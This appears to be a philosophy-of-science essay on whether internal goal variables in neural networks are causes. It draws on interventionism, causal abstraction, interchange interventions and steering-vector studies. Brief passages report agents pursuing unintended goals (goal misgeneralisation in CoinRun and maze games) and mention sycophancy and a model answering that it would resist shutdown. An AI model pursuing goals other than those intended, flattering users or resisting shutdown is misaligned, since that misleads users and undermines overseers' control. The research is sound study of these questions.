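Yablo introduced proportionality as the requirement that a cause be "just enough" for its effect. On this view, it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree, not as a condition for a causal claim to be true. He holds that we should prefer, other things being equal, the true causal claim that most fully represents what the effect depends on. The claim that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet rather than some other colour leaves out the fact that the pigeon also pecks at maroon.

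Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, points out that a more specific cause need not leave anything out. Suppose a picture weighing 32 pounds falls from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. We can explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, or by giving its exact weight and the rule that anything over 20 pounds will fall. The second explanation is just as informative. Woodward replied that the extra detail is unnecessary, though not wrong. By Hitchcock's reasoning, the exact activations together with the rule for using them explain the maze network's move as completely as G does.

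Hitchcock also sees a reason to prefer the exact weight. "Over 20 pounds" is tailored to one hook, whereas the weight in pounds also helps determine the picture's shipping cost and whether someone can lift it. Woodward accepts this and suggests we should often choose the level of detail for a whole family of variables at once. Temperature, pressure and volume form such a family because each depends on the others at the same level of detail.

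A goal variable that helps to explain a network's moves, detours and destination across many mazes is much more useful than one tailored to a single left turn. But if the network also used h1 to control its speed, a model of both speed and direction would need h1 itself, because G is too coarse to explain the speed.

### The objection that interventionism allows too many variables

Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that interventionists cannot justify preferring moderately high-level causes like "red". An earlier version of Woodward's principle required each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this requirement, but so does one whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan", since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The requirement therefore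 does not favour the higher-level variable.

Requiring the variable to cover every circumstance that could bring about the effect or its absence excludes scarlet and cyan, but it makes the variable too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. The variable would then have to be "a red target or food or tickling or stimulation", which explains very little about why the pigeon pecked.

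Interventionists could respond by also favouring stable relationships, which need fewer background conditions. The link from red to pecking needs good light, for example, while the link from the lumped variable needs the background conditions for every item on the list. But Franklin-Hall points out that one can build the conditions into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food with enough air circulating to carry its smell, or ...". Such a variable is perfectly stable and covers every circumstance in which the pigeon pecks, but we learn from it only that one of them has occurred.

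We can define a similar variable for the maze. Assume the two targets, A and B, are always on opposite sides, and let V be "yes" if G is A and A lies to the left, or if G is B and B lies to the left, and "no" otherwise. Both ways of setting V to "yes" make the network turn left, so V passes the test of conditional irrelevance perfectly. But we can't tell from "it turned left because V was yes" which target the network was pursuing.

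Woodward answers that the revised principle compares variables by how much of the effect's dependence they represent. The scarlet-and-cyan variable is worse than "red" because it omits all the other colours. The lumped variable is worse because it hides that its parts can vary separately. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon whatever colour the target is, and a blindfold would stop the colour from having any effect without interfering with the tickling. Only a model with separate variables for colour and tickling represents these facts. V also fails because an experimenter can change the network's target and the layout separately.

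This is a good answer to the charge of vacuity, but it doesn't show that higher-level explanations are better. Franklin-Hall had already objected that if models can have several variables, the most detailed model will always answer the most questions. Woodward thinks this is an exaggeration, because the effect may not depend on the extra details once the higher-level variables are fixed. Even then, Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is *no worse* for that effect.

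Woodward adds that we should compare only explanations that someone can produce. Richard Feynman had helped to create the fundamental theory that governs electrons, but in the mid-1950s he said he did not understand superconductivity. Knowing that an explanation must follow from a theory is different from having the explanation. This restriction matters less for neural networks, because anyone with the weights can write out the calculation for a given move and run it with different activations. Woodward also allows that a derivation can count as produced even if no human can follow it.

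So the case for G as a cause should rest on conditional irrelevance, not on the absence of a low-level alternative. Conditional irrelevance is enough for the four-step argument. Claiming that the goal gives the *best* explanation, even for a reader who could follow all the arithmetic, would require a further argument.

### Precedents from populations of neurons

Neuroscientists already use variables that describe the joint activity of many cells. In 2008, Woodward discussed research that decodes intentions, such as reaching for a particular target, from the activity of a population of neurons. Different patterns of firing can realise the same intention. If they all lead to the same reach, the intention has what Woodward called a realisation-independent relationship to the action. Conditional irrelevance is meant to make this idea more general and precise. Decoding alone does not establish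 such a relationship, and neither does probing a neural network.

A 2026 conference paper, *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, defends these variables on interventionist grounds. Many neurons in the cortex respond to several features of a task at once, so researchers often cannot assign each feature to its own cell. They instead treat the whole population's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The points often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold, and positions on it represent the features that matter to the task. Artificial networks similarly store information in combinations of units.

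One objection is that such models only redescribe what the neurons compute. The paper replies that experimenters can change specific features of the computation by intervening on the population-level variables. Another objection is that individual neurons are the real causes. The paper responds with the interventionist answer to the exclusion problem and with evidence that the population-level patterns persist across animals and as the neurons themselves change.

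That persistence makes conditional irrelevance plausible but doesn't test it directly. Two animals may behave alike when different cells carry the same pattern, but they may also differ in other ways that compensate for the difference in cells. A direct test would put one animal's neurons into several states that realise the same population-level value, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the animal does the same thing each time. This is very hard to do in a brain, but in an artificial network an experimenter can rerun the same maze with as many realisers of the same target as the test requires.

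## Causal abstraction, the formal test that one model describes another

To say that the maze network picks a target and then works out how to reach it is to propose a causal model with several variables and connections between them. *Causal abstraction* is a formal relation between a simple model like this and a detailed one. It holds when interventions on the simple model have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the detailed one.

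*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) credits several groups with the theory. Krzysztof Chalupka and others studied how to cluster many small variables into a few large ones, and applied the idea to weather patterns. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and others defined when two causal models are consistent descriptions of the same system. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced a stricter version, in which each high-level variable has a separate set of low-level ones. Geiger and colleagues generalised the theory to cover the edits that researchers make to neural networks, including edits to combinations of units.

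### From activations to a simple model

In Pearl's account, a causal model has an equation for each variable. A simple model of the maze network might have four variables: the colour of a square, which side A is on, the target G, and the move. G is A if the square is red and B if it is blue, and the move is towards the side G is on.

An *alignment* connects this model to the network. It sorts the network's units into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the simple model, leaving out any units the simple model ignores. For each group, it has a rule that translates the units' values into a value of the simple variable. Here h1 and h2 form the group for G, and a sum of at least 1 translates as A. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging each group's values into fewer values.

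Suppose the square is blue, A lies to the left, and h1 and h2 are 0.3 and 0.4. An experimenter could intervene first and translate afterwards. Setting the activations to 0.2 and 0.8 makes the network turn left, and the sum of 1.0 translates as G = A. Or the experimenter could translate first, turning the edit into do(G = A), and then intervene on the simple model, which also gives G = A and a left turn. The simple model abstracts the network if the two routes agree for every intervention that the alignment covers. In symbols,

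τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the simple model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is its translation, τ translates the network's values into the simple model's, and "Solve" gives the values that all the variables take once the model has run.

This defines do(G = A) as every edit that sets h1 and h2 to a pair that translates to A under the alignment. All these edits must lead to the same move, so the equation includes conditional irrelevance. Setting h2 alone has no translation because h2 is only part of G's group. Researchers usually also leave a group's activations untranslated if no input produces them. This excludes some unnatural states, but natural values for one group can still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the layer.

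### Swapping activations and scoring the results

Nobody can check the equation for every intervention on a large network, so researchers test a sample of interchange interventions. They choose a *base* input and a *source* input, run the network on the source, and record the activations in the group they are testing. Then they run the network on the base with those activations copied in. They make the same swap in the simple model and compare the two outputs.

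In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 3 and 5, and the source input is 4, 5 and 6. In the simple model, copying the source's intermediate sum, 9, into the base run gives 9 + 5 = 14. If copying the activations that supposedly hold this sum makes the network output 14 too, that is evidence for the hypothesis. The original runs give 9 for the base and 15 for the source, so the network could not have produced 14 by repeating either answer.

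The same test works on the maze network. Take four mazes:

| Maze | Square | Side of A | h1 | h2 | Target | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | left | 0.9 | 0.3 | A | left |
| 2 | red | right | 0.2 | 0.8 | A | right |
| 3 | blue | left | 0.3 | 0.4 | B | right |
| 4 | blue | right | 0.6 | 0.1 | B | left |

The next table uses mazes 1 and 3 as bases. It compares an alignment that assigns both units to G with one that assigns only h2.

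| Base | Source | Simple model's prediction | Copying h1 and h2 | Copying h2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | left | sum 1.0, left | sum 1.7, left |
| 1 | 3 | right | sum 0.7, right | sum 1.3, left |
| 1 | 4 | right | sum 0.7, right | sum 1.0, left |
| 3 | 1 | left | sum 1.2, left | sum 0.6, right |
| 3 | 2 | left | sum 1.0, left | sum 1.1, left |
| 3 | 4 | right | sum 0.7, right | sum 0.4, right |

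*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. It is 100 per cent (6 out of 6) for the alignment with both units and 50 per cent (3 out of 6) for the alignment with h2 alone. The network's ordinary moves are right in all four mazes, so its behaviour alone would not have shown which alignment was better. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are always the same input.

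A score is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were tested. A unit that no later layer uses would get 2 out of 6, because swapping it changes nothing and the target should stay the same in two of the rows. A later unit that stores only the direction of the turn would also get 2 out of 6. The most informative rows are those in which the source differs from the base in both the target and the side of A. When maze 2 is the source and maze 3 is the base, both original runs turn right, but a network whose target has been changed to A in maze 3 should turn left. An unused unit and a unit that stores only the turn would both fail this test.

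### Searching for rotated directions

The imaginary network keeps its target in two units that do nothing else, but in real networks one unit usually helps carry several pieces of information. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its two middle units store the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. When both inputs are 1, the units hold about 1.28 and 0.60, and when only the second input is 1, they hold 0.34 and 0.94. Changing the first input therefore changes both units. Copying only the first unit's value from the second run into the first run gives 0.34 and 0.60, which corresponds to inputs of about 0.12 and 0.68. If the experimenter first rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each input has its own axis and can be swapped separately.

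In the maze network, an experimenter could rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one axis measures the sum of h1 and h2 and the other measures their difference. Copying only the sum from maze 2 into maze 3 sets h1 to 0.45 and h2 to 0.55, which changes the target to A but keeps the difference between the units the same. If that difference carried information about a wall, this edit would preserve the information, whereas copying both activations would replace it.

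Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable in the simple model. The search then takes many pairs of base and source inputs and uses the simple model to compute the correct output for each swap. It rotates the layer's activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce any error in the output, without changing the network's weights. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs the search did not use.

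The method has succeeded where looking at individual units failed. In *hierarchical equality*, a task from research on animal and infant reasoning, the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of circles and a pair of squares are alike. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that researchers in an earlier study could not align this algorithm with groups of units in a trained network, but could after a rotation.

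### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Any map will do if it is one-to-one, so that the experimenter can convert the activations into new coordinates, make a swap and convert them back. Sutter and colleagues proved that with this much freedom, any algorithm can count as an abstraction of any network, as long as five assumptions hold:

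1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so it loses no information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
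5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore numerical rounding.

In the proof, a layer preserves all the information in the input, so a flexible enough map can calculate any variable in the algorithm and put it in its own coordinate. Swapping that coordinate often creates a combination of coordinates that no input would produce. The definition does not specify which activations must correspond to such a combination, so the map can assign it activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

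A network could memorise the correct move for each of 1,000 mazes without representing a target, and a suitable map would still give it a "target" coordinate. When an experimenter swaps this coordinate from maze 2 into maze 3, the simple model predicts a left turn, and the map can convert the result into activations very close to those of some other maze in which the network turns left. The network then turns left as predicted, but only because the map supplied activations for a left turn, so we learn nothing from the swap about how the network chooses its moves.

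A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps in place of rotations. They began with a small network that performed hierarchical equality almost perfectly. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer. That drop would normally suggest that the layer no longer stored the comparisons in an accessible form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

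The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the same task as GPT-2 Small, choosing the right name to end a sentence. The proposed algorithm has one middle variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary is ABBA). Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although these models never learned the task. So in practice an alignment may exist even when the fifth assumption fails.

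The maps did not always succeed. One proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality stores the first object in its middle variable. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted them with over 99 per cent accuracy, but a map trained on the usual 1.28 million never exceeded 55 per cent, even on the training data. They suggest that their maps were too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

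Restricting researchers to rotations could make them miss real variables, because networks may store some information in non-linear ways. But without a restriction, even a perfect score is almost no evidence that a network contains a variable. Any network that satisfied the assumptions and moved as the simple model predicts would count as containing a goal variable, so the second step of the argument for goals as causes would establish nothing beyond how the network behaves.

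### More than one interpretation of the same network

Even sensible alignments may allow several interpretations of one network, which is often harmless. A model of the maze network in terms of G and a model in terms of h1 and h2 can both be correct, since they describe it at different levels of detail. A network might also store its target in one layer and its next turn in a later one, so that one model fits the earlier layer and another fits the later one.

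Two algorithms are in real conflict when they give the same answer to every input but require the same layer to store different things. Sutter and colleagues created such a case with a task on three pairs of objects, where the right answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other records whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether either outer pair does, and answers "true" if both are true. Sutter and colleagues included swaps in the training to make some networks use the first algorithm and others the second, then tested every network for both.

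| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | Accuracy with rotations | Accuracy with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | about 100% | about 100% |
| First | Second | about 75% | almost as high as for the first |
| Second | Second | about 100% | about 100% |
| Second | First | about 65% | about 100% |

These figures are for the second layer, where the training had placed the algorithm's variables in individual units. Rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, while non-linear maps made the two almost indistinguishable. This is good evidence for rotations on this task, but variables in individual units are easy to find with a rotation. A network that learned by itself to pursue a goal might store it in a form that is harder to find this way.

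Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take a different approach to the lack of a unique interpretation. They cite a 2025 result by Maxime Méloux and others that one algorithm can fit many circuits (the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour) and one circuit can fit many algorithms. They therefore treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

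One method estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying what it is. It makes altered copies of each network by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour in question, then measures how well linear maps can convert one network's activations into another's. If a network's activations are at least as close to the other network's as to those of its own altered copies, the two networks probably work the same way. The score ranges from 0, where this comparison always distinguishes the networks, to 1, where it cannot distinguish them.

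Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of choosing the right name, the averages were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

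If researchers had established that a small network contains a goal variable, this method could help them find larger networks that work the same way. It couldn't establish the goal variable itself, because it doesn't test the effect of changing a proposed variable. It also depends on which alignments are permitted. Sun and Toneva note that Sutter's theorem implies that, under mild assumptions, any circuit can implement any interpretation if every alignment is allowed. Comparing implementations would then not distinguish between interpretations.

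### What an alignment should be allowed to do

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem long before neural networks became common. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, implementation becomes trivial. Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider Sutter's theorem a stronger argument of the kind Putnam and Searle made, because causal abstraction already requires the mapping to preserve causal structure.

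Geiger and colleagues defend the principle "no computation without abstraction", which says that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it under some one-to-one map. They are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient. They see a positive side to the theorem, because it means that if a network performs a task, there are always edits that would control it in terms of the algorithm's concepts, and interventionists want an explanation to provide such control. They add that Sutter and colleagues found these edits very difficult to identify and could not extract them from networks with several layers. This overstates the difficulty, since the experiments reached nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers of the small trained network and 100 per cent on untrained language models.

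Their own example, a circuit for hierarchical equality with two middle variables, shows how permissive the condition is. One variable records whether the first pair of objects matches, but no later step uses it. The other calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Neither variable stores whether the second pair matches, but the two together determine it, since the second pair matches exactly when the recorded result for the first pair agrees with the final answer. Under a map based on this fact, the circuit counts as an implementation of the algorithm that checks each pair separately.

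Requiring the variable to be a genuine representation would not solve the problem of permissive maps, at least under the three conditions that Geiger and colleagues list. The state must carry information about something, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. G satisfies all three. It normally indicates the colour of the square, the network uses it to choose a move, and after a swap it can be A although the square is blue. These are reasonable conditions for saying that a network represents its target, but by Geiger and colleagues' own account, the odd circuit satisfies them too.

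The conditions on interventions seem more useful here. In a corresponding maze network, one unit would record the square's colour without affecting anything, and another would calculate the move directly from the colour and the layout. To "change the target" under the permissive map, the experimenter would have to set the first unit and also rewrite how the second calculates the move. The second change violates M2 because it affects the move without going through the recorded colour. The same objection applies to the map for the network that had memorised 1,000 mazes, since that map effectively works out the move from the layout and the new target, then supplies activations for it. For the network to contain a goal variable, its later layers have to compute the move from the target and the layout themselves.

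This gives a reason to prefer rotations that doesn't depend on how networks usually store information. In the maze, the correct move is left if the target is A and A is on the left, or if the target is B and A is on the right. A rotation can't compute this rule, because it only adds up weighted activations. So if a rotated swap produces the correct move in every layout, the network probably does most of the computation. Using rotations is only a partial safeguard, however. Searches for rotations have sometimes scored better than chance on random networks, and Sutter and colleagues found that rotations could score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the search had learned part of the task.

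The restriction to linear maps may hide real variables. Researchers have found that small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a non-linear form. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but such cases may exist. A successful rotation is therefore some evidence for a goal variable, but a failed search rules out only goal variables of the kind it could find. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps.

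Another remedy is to require that the alignment work on new kinds of input. The map in Sutter's proof amounts to extreme overfitting, since building it requires knowing in advance what output each swap should produce. Most of the experiments on names tested the maps on new sentences containing names from their training data, and these tests did not separate the trained model from the untrained one. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still reached 100 per cent and rotations did fairly well.

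Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation matters most when we want to predict what a system will do. Suppose a child can look at two pairs of shapes or faces and judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child uses the general algorithm, this ability should extend to arrows pointing up and down. A 2025 study by Jing Huang and others found that variables located in language models with linear maps helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two numbers might be tested on prices in Turkish lira.

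For the maze network, a researcher could fit the alignment on mazes where a coloured square marks the target, freeze it, and then test it on mazes with new walls and layouts where a written instruction specifies the target instead. If swaps along the same direction still sent the network to the other target, the alignment could hardly have memorised the answers. If the swaps failed, the direction might still control the target in mazes with coloured squares, but the researcher would have no reason to describe it as the network's goal in general.

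## How stable the link from goal to behaviour must be

If swapping activations redirects the maze network only when a coloured square marks the target, one could conclude that the network's goal isn't a cause of its behaviour, or that it is a cause only in those mazes. Which conclusion is right depends on how stable a relation must be to count as causal.

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, calls a relation between variables *invariant* if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions on them. One example is a spring that obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is how far the spring is stretched, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is a constant. The equation would still hold if someone stretched the spring a little more or less, but it would fail if they stretched it much too far. It also fails at extreme temperatures and for many other springs. Woodward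 still thinks it explains the force this spring exerts, as long as it holds for the spring's present length and for some range of other lengths.

The minimum is therefore quite low, since only some interventions on the cause must change the effect as the relation predicts. In the maze network, at least some edits that change G from A to B must make the network go to B. A relation that holds under no interventions explains nothing. Above this minimum, stability is a matter of degree, and it includes stability across background conditions, such as the temperature of the spring or the layout of the maze. Woodward prefers degrees to the traditional division between laws of nature and accidents because most of the generalisations that biologists use fit neither category well. A relation that holds over a wider range also gives a deeper explanation, because we can use it to answer more questions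 about what would have happened if things had been different.

### Laws and mere correlations

An invariant relation can have exceptions. According to Mendel's principle of segregation, each of an organism's two copies of a gene goes into half of its eggs or sperm, but some genes get into more than half. Natural selection produced this pattern and could undo it. Woodward argues that biologists can still use the principle to explain how common a gene becomes in a population that follows it, because making the gene rarer or more harmful would not by itself disrupt the principle.

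A relation can also be universal without being invariant. Every region of space has background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but heating one region would not heat the others. The regions match because they share a cause in the early universe. Similarly, if every ball in an urn is red, adding a ball of another colour will not turn it red.

By the same standard, a variable that controlled the maze network's destination in a few hundred mazes would be a better candidate for a cause than one that merely matched the destination in a million mazes.

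### The same outcome by different routes

Changing a goal should change where the network ends up, but it needn't change the next move in the same way every time. For example, suppose that in two mazes A is two squares to the right of the start and B is two squares to the left. The first maze is open, but in the second a wall blocks the way left, and the only route to B begins with a step to the right. The experimenter applies each edit to the goal at every step of the run.

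| Edit | Open maze | Maze with a wall on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the target is A | right, right; reaches A | right, right; reaches A |
| Set the target to B | left, left; reaches B | right, up, left, left, left, down; reaches B |
| Push the network left | left, left; reaches B | walks into the wall |

The last two edits produce the same behaviour in the open maze but not in the second maze, where an edit that always produces "turn left" gets the network stuck, while a network whose target is B goes round the wall.

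The first move in the second maze is "right" whether the target is A or B, so an experimenter who recorded only that move would conclude that the goal had no effect. The relation between the target and the next move therefore changes from maze to maze, but the relation that should be invariant, between the target and the destination, stays the same.

Some rival explanations would still fit the results from both mazes. For example, the edit might make the network seek the left-hand edge of the maze and go round walls to get there. Each background condition an experimenter varies helps rule out a different mistaken explanation.

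| What the experimenter varies | Mistake this could reveal |
|---|---|
| The positions of the targets | The edit sends the network to a place or a side, not to a target |
| The starting point | The edit triggers one memorised route |
| Obstacles, including new ones during a run | The edit sets movements, not a destination |
| The wording of an instruction, or the look of the targets | The edit controls the response to a particular word or colour |
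| The training seed | The result is peculiar to one network |

The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, so changing it produces a different network. Woodward holds that an explanation of a system's behaviour depends on what would happen if someone intervened on that system, whatever other systems do. A goal can therefore be a cause in one network even if no other training run produces a similar goal. Variation across seeds matters for claims about what a training method tends to produce.

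How widely a researcher must vary the other conditions depends on the claim. Having target B caused one left turn if changing the target in that maze would have changed the turn. A variable that only sets the next turn could pass that test, so a variable called a *goal* should also bring the network to the same target by different routes in at least several layouts. Someone who claims that the network pursues B in mazes in general needs evidence from a fair sample of the mazes they have in mind. A developer who plans to rely on an edit in a released system needs evidence from the conditions the system will meet in use.

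### When two goals agree in training

The need for varied conditions is clearest when two possible goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles and enemies. The agent got a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

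In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in new conditions keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. One way to distinguish this from incompetence is to compare two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second is that it is a device that isn't optimising anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent gets little of the intended reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second.

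Other games gave similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it was following colour more than shape. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys became plentiful it tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

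While the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that wants coins and an agent that wants to go right take the same path, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching them in training. Editing the network has the same limitation if the experimenter uses only training levels. An edit that seems to switch on the goal "reach the coin" might instead switch on "go right". To find out, the experimenter has to put the coin in the middle of a level and then make the edit. If the edit switches on "reach the coin", the agent should go to the coin wherever it is. If the agent runs past the coin, the experimenter has mislabelled the variable.

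The agent's true goal may also not match either label exactly. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the CoinRun network that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a goal that researchers find in one part of a network may not control the rest.

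Developers can reduce the ambiguity during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a more general remedy, which is to train the agent on the environments where it falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In grid worlds, such methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied environments, though they did not always find the policy that minimises this worst-case shortfall. Better training makes the intended goal more likely, but an experimenter still has to test a particular network where the two goals lead to different behaviour to learn which one it has.

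### How reliably steering works

Much of the evidence on whether an internal edit has the same effect across inputs comes from experiments that steer language models. These experiments usually target traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and test the model by having it choose between two answers. Picking the answer "I would resist being shut down" does not show that a model is trying to stay switched on. The results are therefore better evidence about how stable the effects of edits are than about goals.

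In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, using the models Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They made each vector from answers that displayed a trait and answers that did not. Steering often worked on average, but in several datasets it moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs.

Part of the reason is that, in many datasets, the edit worked much better for one answer letter than for the other, much like the edit that always pushes left. The answer that displayed the trait was labelled "A" in some questions and "B" in others, and an edit that controlled the trait should make the model more likely to choose that answer under either label. The imbalance appeared even though the experimenters had balanced the letters when making the vector. Tan and colleagues also added instructions that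 encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to remain easy to steer, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5.

Later work found the same unevenness. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 datasets on Llama 2 and found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models did not improve, and some got worse.

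Whether an edit works also depends on its strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the answer expressed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. Between 11 and 23 per cent of answers met both conditions, depending on the model and method. These averages include many strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. But the strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts.

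Results can be much steadier when steering strengths are chosen in advance for each case. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) selected settings for seven traits in four models and then tested them on new questions. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones. When Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, or the reverse, 14 of 16 effects had the intended sign. Among the nine conditions with a clear effect on the original subject, a median of 46.5 per cent of the effect remained on the other subject.

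Raj also let the models write freely and had another model score the answers from 0 to 4. Steering moved the sycophancy score as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Raj concludes that each edit has an operating range that depends on the model, the trait and the test, much as a spring has a range of lengths over which Hooke's law holds.

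Another way to measure stability is to change the language. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the benefit of steering Gemma 2 in English with the benefit in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Outside English, edits to activations kept between 43 and 92 per cent of their benefit, while a carefully written prompt kept all of it. For most methods, the intended concept still appeared about as often, and the loss came from less relevant or less fluent answers. The loss therefore depends partly on what else the edit disturbs.

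Some edits are highly reliable. A *function vector* carries a task, such as putting a verb into the past tense. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a past-tense vector made six models produce past tenses with 82 to 98 per cent accuracy, using the best layer and strength for each. Across all 12 tasks, steering almost never lowered average accuracy. It worked best on tasks the models could already do.

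Function vectors can still depend heavily on the form of the prompts that produced them. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made vectors for "give the opposite" from prompts in several formats. They added each vector to an English prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French. Before a vector was added, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation of "salty". The table shows which continuation gained the most probability, in percentage points, for vectors built from the components with the largest causal effects on the task and for vectors built from those that represented the concept most consistently across formats.

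| Prompts used to make the vector | Components with the largest effects | Most consistent components |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open question | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The left-hand column is strong evidence that those vectors carried both the idea of an opposite and a language or an answer format. In each of the four models tested, the two sets of top five components did not overlap. In the paper's title, "invariance" means that a representation looks the same in every format. In Woodward's sense, the second set of components had the more invariant effect, although the first set often had the larger effect.

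### Whether a narrow range refutes the claim

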